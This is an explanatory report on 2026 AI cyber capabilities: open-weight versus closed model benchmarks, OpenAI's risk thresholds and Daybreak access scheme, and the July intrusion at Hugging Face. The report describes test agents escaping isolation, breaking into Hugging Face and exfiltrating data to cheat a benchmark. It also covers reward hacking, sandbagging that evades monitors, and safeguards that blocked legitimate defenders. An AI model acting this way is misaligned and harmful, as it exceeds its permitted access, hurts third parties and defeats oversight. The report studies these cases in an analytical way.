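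Anthropic competes with Z.ai by selling access to closed models, and it benefits if customers and governments come to see downloadable ones as dangerous. Fasano and colleagues' emphasis on GLM-5.3's weak safeguards fits that interest. Their capability result fits it less well, because a company gains little by showing that a free model nearly equals one it had withheld as exceptional. CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute, which don't sell models, also found a large improvement, so the general finding doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

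Irregular's tests, published in October, showed a much larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's closed model from September, completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. As AsiaOne notes, the two sets of scenarios were not identical, but they would have to differ greatly in difficulty to explain the gap between 23% and 90%.

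Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and published its results on October 30. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on 8 of the 41 flaws and could run code of the attacker's choosing on 7 of those. GLM-5.2 reached the top tier on none and Opus 4.8 on one. Four weeks earlier, the institute had concluded from its test of GLM-5.2 that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

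### Why the same model scored 4% and 61%

Evaluators have published very different ExploitBench scores for the same model weights. The Japanese institute reports its scores out of 16, and the table converts them to percentages.

| Evaluator | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Attempts per flaw for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | Not stated |
| CAISI | 21.4%, then 24% in the joint test with AISI | About 61% | Three, counting the best |
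| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | One |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | One |

GLM-5.3 looked worse than its predecessor in the Japanese institute's first result. When the institute examined the records, it found that the model had worked on 32 of the 41 flaws but never submitted anything for grading.

The institute then changed three settings in the software around the model, which controlled whether the model used its reasoning mode and whether it could still see its earlier reasoning as it worked. Submissions rose from 19 to 181, and the average score rose more than thirteenfold. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it doesn't know which mattered most. It also appears to have compared GLM-5.3 with its earlier score for Opus 4.8, 32.6%, so GLM-5.3's lead could partly reflect the better settings.

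CAISI's 61% is higher than the other scores at least partly because CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three tries at each flaw and counted only the best. Allowing for that, the scores from Z.ai, CAISI and Japan's revised test agree fairly well.

Anthropic's much lower figure of 12% counts only working exploits, not partial progress. This choice can greatly change a model's reported success rate. In the Japanese test of browser hacking, GLM-5.3 earned 52% of the available points but achieved full code execution on 7 of 41 flaws, or 17%.

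Memorized code may also have raised some of GLM-5.3's scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. A model that has memorized the original program can identify a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This would not help it find a zero-day in real software, because the memorized version already contains the flaw.

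The model broke no rule by doing this, and Irregular has seen closed models do the same. In another test, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to write out code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. Irregular calls this reward hacking, getting the result a test rewards while ignoring the test's conditions. A grader that checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes.

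ExploitBench is a public benchmark, so the same doubt applies to it. The Japanese institute says it can't tell whether GLM-5.3 worked out its exploits or drew on published analyses in its training data. The institute also tested the browser engine on its own, without the other protections of a complete browser. Seven working exploits under these conditions are strong evidence that the model can write advanced attack code, but they don't show that it could break into an ordinary user's computer through an up-to-date browser.

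### What open-weight models cost to run

Open-weight models can partly offset their weakness by being cheap. AISI compared costs using the developers' advertised prices for their own services.

| Model | One 100-million-token run on a cyber range | One narrow task, compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

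The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so the prices are for equal results. Opus 4.6 cost about two and a half times as much as GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose charges may differ.

An attacker could pay for about 70 range runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra runs help only if V4-Pro has some chance of success, so low prices matter most for tasks a model can already do, such as checking thousands of programs for a familiar kind of bug.

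In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 used more tokens than either GLM-5.2 or the closed model Opus 4.8 to reach the first stage of an exploit, but it cost less than Opus 4.8, at an estimated $3.70 compared with $7.26. Its attempts at all 41 flaws took about 74 hours of running time and cost $679, or $97 for each of the seven flaws on which it achieved code execution. A criminal would probably pay more for a usable attack, because these were known flaws and the test left out much of the browser's protection.

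All these prices assume that another company runs the model. Someone who wants to avoid any outside monitoring needs their own hardware. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights and K3 has 2.8 trillion. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight, or about 750 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.2 needs at least six of them, and K3 would need about twenty at the same precision. A company or a criminal group with money can rent that many, but a teenager with a gaming computer can't run either model at this precision. Some attackers have reportedly avoided paying by running open-weight models on hijacked cloud systems, according to a remark by the Japanese institute relayed by 日本時事新聞.

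### Catching up or keeping pace

The published estimates of the cyber gap don't show a steady decline.

| Source | Open-weight models | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research | Compared with closed models up to early 2026 | 5.7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
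| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many cyber benchmarks into one index. Barry and CAISI differ by only two or three months on GLM-5.3, but the jump in capability falls between their estimates. CAISI's four months, counted back from the model's release in August, lead to April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Barry's six or seven months lead to January or February, before the jump. By the end of August, then, people could download a model at roughly the April level if CAISI is right, but not if Barry is right and also counts from the release date.

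The detailed results support CAISI's estimate for writing exploits, though not all of them do. GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview in Anthropic's comparison. On ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's results suggest that Mythos Preview achieves code execution on about 12 flaws in a single run (two thirds of the 18 it managed over three runs). GLM-5.3 managed 7 in the Japanese test, which is still a large advance on K3 and GLM-5.2, which managed none.

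When AISI published its comparison in July, it warned that open-weight models might not match the jump in April, even though they had matched the closed models of February. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. Open-weight models following the same trend, 4 to 7 months behind, would have needed 11 to 14 months to reach Mythos Preview's level. GLM-5.3 came close in exploit development after four months, which means that open-weight models jumped too.

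Irregular's 3 scenarios out of 13 suggest that open-weight models trail further behind on long attacks. Developers can let a model practise short tasks with a clear result millions of times, but long attacks give it fewer chances to learn, and each takes longer. This may be why open-weight models catch up sooner on benchmarks of single skills than on simulated networks. The gap that matters most to a company would then be larger than the one most headlines report.

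General benchmarks give another reason to suspect that the published gaps are too small. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open-weight models trail by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 on private ones, probably because developers train on the public tests or on very similar tasks. It also finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, when it was smallest. Some of the difference may be artificial, since testers often run open-weight models through outside providers whose set-ups can reduce performance, and closed models may have been exposed to some of the private tests. Epoch AI's index of general capability gives a smaller gap, but it shows no sign of closing either. Epoch's estimate was three months at first and four months for the period since January 2026.

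Part of any apparent change in the gap comes from when it is measured. The gap shrinks on the day a strong open-weight model appears, then grows by a month every month until the next one. If GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of April, the gap was four months at its release and eight in early December, unless a newer open-weight model had matched a later closed one by then. An evaluator who measures only on release days will always find the gap near its smallest.

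GPT-6 Astra widened the gap in scores soon after GLM-5.3 had narrowed it. Astra appeared in September and later solved Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's ranges, where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The recent pattern therefore looks more like closed models jumping ahead and open-weight models following than like a steadily shrinking gap. If open-weight models again follow after 4 to 7 months, one will match Astra between January and April 2027. That forecast is more plausible for writing exploits, where GLM-5.3 has already followed one such jump, than for attacking a whole network unaided.

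## Risk thresholds and restricted access at the closed laboratories

A high score on a hacking test does not by itself require a developer to do anything. OpenAI held back parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it had already set rules for a model that good at breaking into computers. Such rules depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a developer defines in advance and links to particular safeguards.

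The thresholds that applied to Astra come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which deals only with severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that closed one hospital for a week would fall well short of that.

### From a test score to a duty

OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Scores on one capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as if every new model could reach High, the lower of its two thresholds.

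To estimate what an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a minimum because someone may later find a better way to use the model. If the company plans to publish the weights, its testers should also consider what fine-tuning could add.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study. The scores inform this decision but don't determine it. If the model has crossed the threshold, a second report describes how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this and how well they work. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's top management can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

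### High and Critical

A model rated High makes existing kinds of attack much easier to carry out on a large scale, while one rated Critical creates a kind of danger with no clear precedent.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Secure the model during development. Have safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
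| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Keep the risk low during development as well as after release |

"Hardened" means well protected, like an up-to-date browser with several layers of defence and unlike the bakery's order form. The framework does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a target hardened. Both omissions mattered when OpenAI had to rate Astra.

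The duties at the Critical level begin earlier because a model that capable is dangerous before any customer can use it. Someone could steal its weights, or it could attack real systems during a test.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic calls the 2025 version's standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague". The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the critic finds it unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The objection is fair, because the threshold determines when OpenAI must act but leaves OpenAI to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient.

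The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A sufficiently capable open-weight model could count as such a release, since its users can remove most of its protections.

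### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, identifies that model as the first, as did Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, at the time. Some later accounts wrongly name GPT-5.6 Sol.

The rating was a precaution. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). Acting without proof made sense because a test can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do.

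OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. It also used classifiers to look for suspicious activity and sent risky requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI expected this to affect very few requests, but a defender whose work looked like an attack could have requests sent to the weaker model.

OpenAI gave the later GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, the same High rating. In OpenAI's tests, Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself.

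### Trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI runs a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, now also called Daybreak, for defenders who would otherwise be blocked. It first invited security teams that needed a more capable or permissive model to express interest in an invitation-only programme. It later widened the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less security work and could analyse programs without their source code.

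GPT-5.5-Cyber followed as a preview on May 7, and a full version came out on June 22. The preview mainly refused fewer requests than the ordinary model, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable (Vaughan, 2026, *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI*).

On August 10, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the screening that would otherwise block many security requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which also reached High but not Critical.

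OpenAI measures the effect of the tiers by the share of requests a model completes. The table combines OpenAI's August figures with those in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with Astra.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
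| Imitate an attacker in an authorised test | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests, such as combining several exploits | 1.5% | 2.0% | – | 3.5% |

With Blue access, either model completes every request in OpenAI's test for finding, analysing and patching flaws. Advanced requests require Red access, with which GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of them. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3%, and security researchers had complained that it kept refusing their requests.

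These percentages measure how readily the models comply with requests, not how capable they are. GPT-5.6-Cyber is better than Sol at some tasks, including judging how serious a new flaw is. But Sol with Blue access did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, and wrote better reports on the flaws it found. The main benefit of Red access is that the model refuses fewer requests. A criminal would therefore have reason to steal a Red account even if its model were no more capable than the public one.

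### The delay of Astra

OpenAI had already paused some training before it suspected that Astra was Critical. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it intended to release. The two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the breach.

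OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could act through tools.

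The framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. It could argue that it met the condition for continuing as soon as it specified those controls, and that on August 7 it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. A stricter reading would require all development to stop until the company had written a general standard that someone else could check. The framework's wording allows either reading.

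OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still working on the new version on August 18. When a company has to interpret its own rule quickly, with a valuable product waiting, the rule is weaker than it seemed before a release depended on it.

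OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run was on hold and that much of its work with Astra remained paused. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

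OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra went on sale on September 3, just under four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI gave no earlier release date in these announcements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

### Evidence for the Critical rating

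OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was inflated by flaws the model already knew. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then rebuilt the test with 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

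Other tests point in the same direction. Irregular ran the last three in the table.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what a program does without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Break software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| The seven hardest "Elite" challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
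| Complete a multi-stage attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which OpenAI's own experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel (its central part), some standard tools and a goal. The experts supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents.

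In the browser, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and built a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the copy being tested lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn a new flaw into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

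These results clearly show that Astra can attack some hardened systems without expert help. It is less clear that they show it can attack "many", because the experts' detailed evidence covers only two. Irregular also found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which supports the broader claim, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular probably differ on what separates a hardened system from a fully hardened one.

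OpenAI was still right to choose the higher rating. Rating Astra Critical when it was slightly below that level would have lost the company some weeks and some computing power, whereas rating it too low could have put the same ability on general sale with weaker protection. Later evidence also favours the higher rating, because both Astra models solved AISI's hardest cyber range, though they faced no human defenders and had some accidental help at the start.

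### Selling a Critical model

A model rated Critical can still be sold. OpenAI released Astra to the public with its cyber functions restricted, offered the advanced functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to them through Daybreak Blue.

Several safeguards apply to ordinary users. The model itself refuses prohibited requests. A fast classifier passes conversations about cyber topics to a slower model, which can block an answer. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts that seem risky and can suspend them. It also runs a separate monitor that looks for signs that Astra is going beyond what the user asked for.

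Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests that OpenAI designed to trick its models, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test left out the classifiers, which should catch some of the requests the model didn't refuse. Four outside companies tested the whole system, and none found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ways to get help with writing exploits, and the company then added protections against them.

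OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this in adversarial tests, where testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, and does not report that it happens in normal use. Applying a threshold depends on measuring the ability concerned, so a model that can hide its skill could receive too low a rating.

On November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical for cyber, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. In September it had rated GPT-6 Sol, its cheaper alternative to Astra, only High, so the Sol line had now reached the level that interrupted OpenAI's work in August. As a company sells more models at this level, its safety depends more on safeguards and account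 checks that work every day and less on the care it took over one launch.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of the model's hacking ability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, had no formal cyber threshold at the time, so Anthropic restricted the model at its own discretion.

Anthropic gave selected companies and maintainers of important software access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, rather than selling the model, so that they could find and repair flaws before others had similar tools. Anthropic counts more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found through the project. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes OpenAI's scheme as a more open but still controlled alternative to the tightly restricted Mythos.

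Anthropic's approach has since become more like OpenAI's, in that it now decides who may use a model separately from who may use it for hacking. It sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Fable, which has cyber safeguards, while vetted users can get the model without those safeguards as Mythos.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets a "critical capability level" for models that help people carry out high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause severe additional harm. Google DeepMind also sets lower alert levels so that it can respond before a model reaches that point. Its threshold is based on the additional harm that would follow, whereas OpenAI's definition mostly describes tasks that a tester can set and score. Additional harm is closer to what people care about but harder to test, because it depends on who the attackers are and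 what tools they already have.

A published threshold makes it easier for outsiders to check a company's decisions, but it doesn't by itself make those decisions more cautious. The company with no cyber threshold withheld its model from general sale, while the one with the most detailed definition released a Critical model within a month of the first warning.

### Who counts as a defender

Daybreak applicants must prove their identity, protect their accounts, accept limits on what they may do and make legal statements about their work. Since September 1, individual members have needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI is also taking steps to restrict access for high-risk organisations and countries.

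These checks are better at keeping out outsiders than at stopping approved users from misusing their access. The bakery's tester can prove who she is and whom she works for. An impostor would have to lie, which leaves a trail, or take over somebody else's account. But proof of identity doesn't reveal what a person intends, and the tester could use her access against another shop. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that even trusted users' accounts could be stolen or used for unauthorised work, so it continues to monitor those users.

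In its August announcement, OpenAI lists the types of check but not the standard an applicant has to meet. An established security company can probably satisfy almost any standard. It is harder to decide whether to give access to a student who finds software flaws as a hobby, or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program under a pseudonym. Both may be useful defenders, but on paper they can look much like the people the scheme is meant to exclude.

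OpenAI has also tried other ways to reach more defenders. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that security companies would build OpenAI's cyber models into their products and services. Through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help. A hospital with no security researchers is more likely to benefit from a product it already uses than from an account designed for experts. But each security company brings in users whom OpenAI may know only indirectly, and the checks on those users are only as good as that company's own.

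### False alarms

OpenAI warned before launch that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. They could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may be able to review a paused task and continue, but a task running through a customer's own software stops.

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be malicious. Having a slower model review flagged conversations, as OpenAI does, reduces false alarms but can't eliminate them, because an attacker and a security tester may send exactly the same request.

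Some refusals are also deliberate. Without Blue access, Astra completes only 2.4% of requests for an exploit that would prove a flaw is real. A programmer who suspects a flaw in their own software can still get help repairing it, but will rarely get an exploit that might convince a doubtful colleague. OpenAI has decided that withholding this help from the public does less harm than giving it to attackers. That may well be correct, but the harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong and may not know that they could apply for access. Hugging Face gained trusted access after the July intrusion, when it was already dealing with an attack.

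### A developer that judges itself

OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the safeguards and earns money from the release. A lower rating would let it release a product sooner, though a Critical rating also advertises how powerful the product is. Astra shows that OpenAI is willing to give its own model the higher rating, but not what the company would do if the safeguards looked inadequate and a competitor were about to overtake it.

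Outside organisations provide some check. The system card includes Irregular's results even where they seem hard to reconcile with the Critical rating, and AISI has tested the models independently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with external testers, and ranked Anthropic first overall. The index gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades, so OpenAI's lead is weak evidence that its process is good enough.

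External testers also work within limits that the developer sets. The four companies that looked for ways around Astra's safeguards had more access than ordinary users, but OpenAI defined what counted as a serious failure. OpenAI's management then decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, and under the framework no outside tester can stop a release.

### From a discovered flaw to an installed patch

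The case for trusted access depends on defenders using a capable model to repair software before attackers get a similar one. Finding flaws is the part of this work that has gone well. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws that could let a user gain extra privileges in one popular operating system kernel. The model had also found three critical flaws in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system.

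Finding a flaw protects users only after maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. The maintainers have to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, write a repair and check that the repair doesn't break something else. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but many maintainers are volunteers who already had little spare time. The clearest completed case in OpenAI's August announcement is a flaw that Google repaired in V8, the browser component that ExploitBench uses. OpenAI was still working with others to report and fix the database, mobile and kernel flaws.

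OpenAI has recognised this bottleneck. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published in June, described a shift from finding flaws towards automating the whole patching process, and reported that the company's models had written patches for browsers, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. Producing patches is probably the most valuable thing a trusted-access scheme can do, because a good patch sent with a report saves the maintainer much of the work. A model that sends 400 reports without patches may only add to the queue.

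Mythos Preview appeared in April, and by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which came close to it at writing browser exploits. If defenders had about four months, they would have needed to finish more than 80 patches a day to repair 10,000 flaws, and users would have needed more time to install them. The share of those flaws that users had patched by the time comparable open-weight models arrived would therefore be a better measure of Project Glasswing's success than Anthropic's total.

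## When safeguards block defenders: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company's staff wanted a language model to help them work out what the agents had done, but the commercial services they tried first blocked their requests, because a request to analyze records of an attack can look much like an attempt to carry one out. They used an open-weight model instead. A few days later, OpenAI announced that the agents had been running on its models.

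### The break-in and the search for its source

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit flaws in software. To see what the models could do, it had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that screen customers' requests. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stuck on their tasks nevertheless reached the internet, messaged each other and began looking for the answers elsewhere. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), which covers an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

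The earliest actions Hugging Face could reconstruct date from July 9. The agents used login keys that some Hugging Face users had left exposed, along with previously unknown flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. On Saturday, July 11, they ran their first commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several clusters (groups of linked servers).

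Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine alerts. The last action in the company's reconstruction dates from July 13.

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion. The company didn't know who was responsible, but it was sure that the intruder was an autonomous system. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* describes some of the signs: the agents repeated steps that had already worked, filled activity logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text, and followed sophisticated moves with pointless commands. Hugging Face considered two possible sources, a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards and an open-weight model that had none.

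OpenAI took longer to find out. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to its technical report. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's network led it to investigate. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day.

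The intrusion therefore came from two closed models run by their own developer, OpenAI, which was neither of the two sources Hugging Face had considered. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold in a version with full safeguards, repeated one of the attacks on another server and copied some private data to a public page.

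The break-in did not improve the agents' results. Most had already obtained the expected answers by cheating in other ways, but they believed the test would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Intent is probably the main obstacle to a prosecution,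 since OpenAI didn't direct its models to attack anyone outside the test.

### What the agents reached

The known damage grew as the investigations continued. On July 16, Hugging Face reported only that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, and it was still checking whether customers' data was involved. It gave a fuller account on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, and OpenAI's report followed on August 26. The table combines the three accounts.

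| Part of Hugging Face | What the companies found |
|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering |
| Published software packages | Clean |
| Customers' content | Agents accessed five datasets, apparently connected with the tests they were trying to pass |
| Customer records | Agents read technical data about search queries |
| Production servers | Agents ran commands on 41 and took full control of at least one |
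| Private source code | Agents downloaded four repositories and changed one, but the change never reached a released product |
| Credentials | Agents took keys to cloud services, databases, the company's private network and its staff messaging system |

The finding of no tampering matters more than the number of servers, because a change to a popular model could reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards. Investigators have no evidence of changes to the files that other users rely on. However, according to OpenAI's report, the agents did use public dataset pages to pass commands and store stolen material.

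Hugging Face may also have been fortunate that the agents were looking for the answers to a test and had no use for most of the platform. A criminal with the same access could have chosen a different target.

Most of this account comes from the two companies involved, though both worked with outside security specialists. METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They studied the agents' behaviour, so their analysis does little to confirm the extent of the damage at Hugging Face.

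### What Hugging Face changed

By July 16, Hugging Face had already taken several measures:

- It closed the flaws through which the agents had run commands.
- It removed the agents' access and rebuilt the servers they had compromised.
- It cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution.
- It added protections to its clusters, including stricter rules on what may run there.
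- It changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

The company also advised users to replace their access keys and review recent activity on their accounts. This was sensible because the agents had started with users' keys, and better protection of Hugging Face's own servers won't stop people from leaving their keys in public.

Hugging Face rebuilt more of its systems than the first announcement suggested. It replaced about a third of its infrastructure with clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance, which draws on a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The agents had left code from their hacking test across the servers, and it closely resembled the tools intruders use to hide. Where staff couldn't tell the two apart, they rebuilt the system.

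These measures protect the platform's own machines from intruders. They don't restrict which models Hugging Face distributes or who can download them.

### A log that looked like an attack

Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. It wanted a language model to put the events in order, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from false trails. A person would need days to do this.

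The staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which had to include large quantities of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face did not name the providers. It then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. GLM-5.2 also helped the staff decode most of the material the agents had encrypted. Running the model locally kept the logs and the credentials they contained inside the company.

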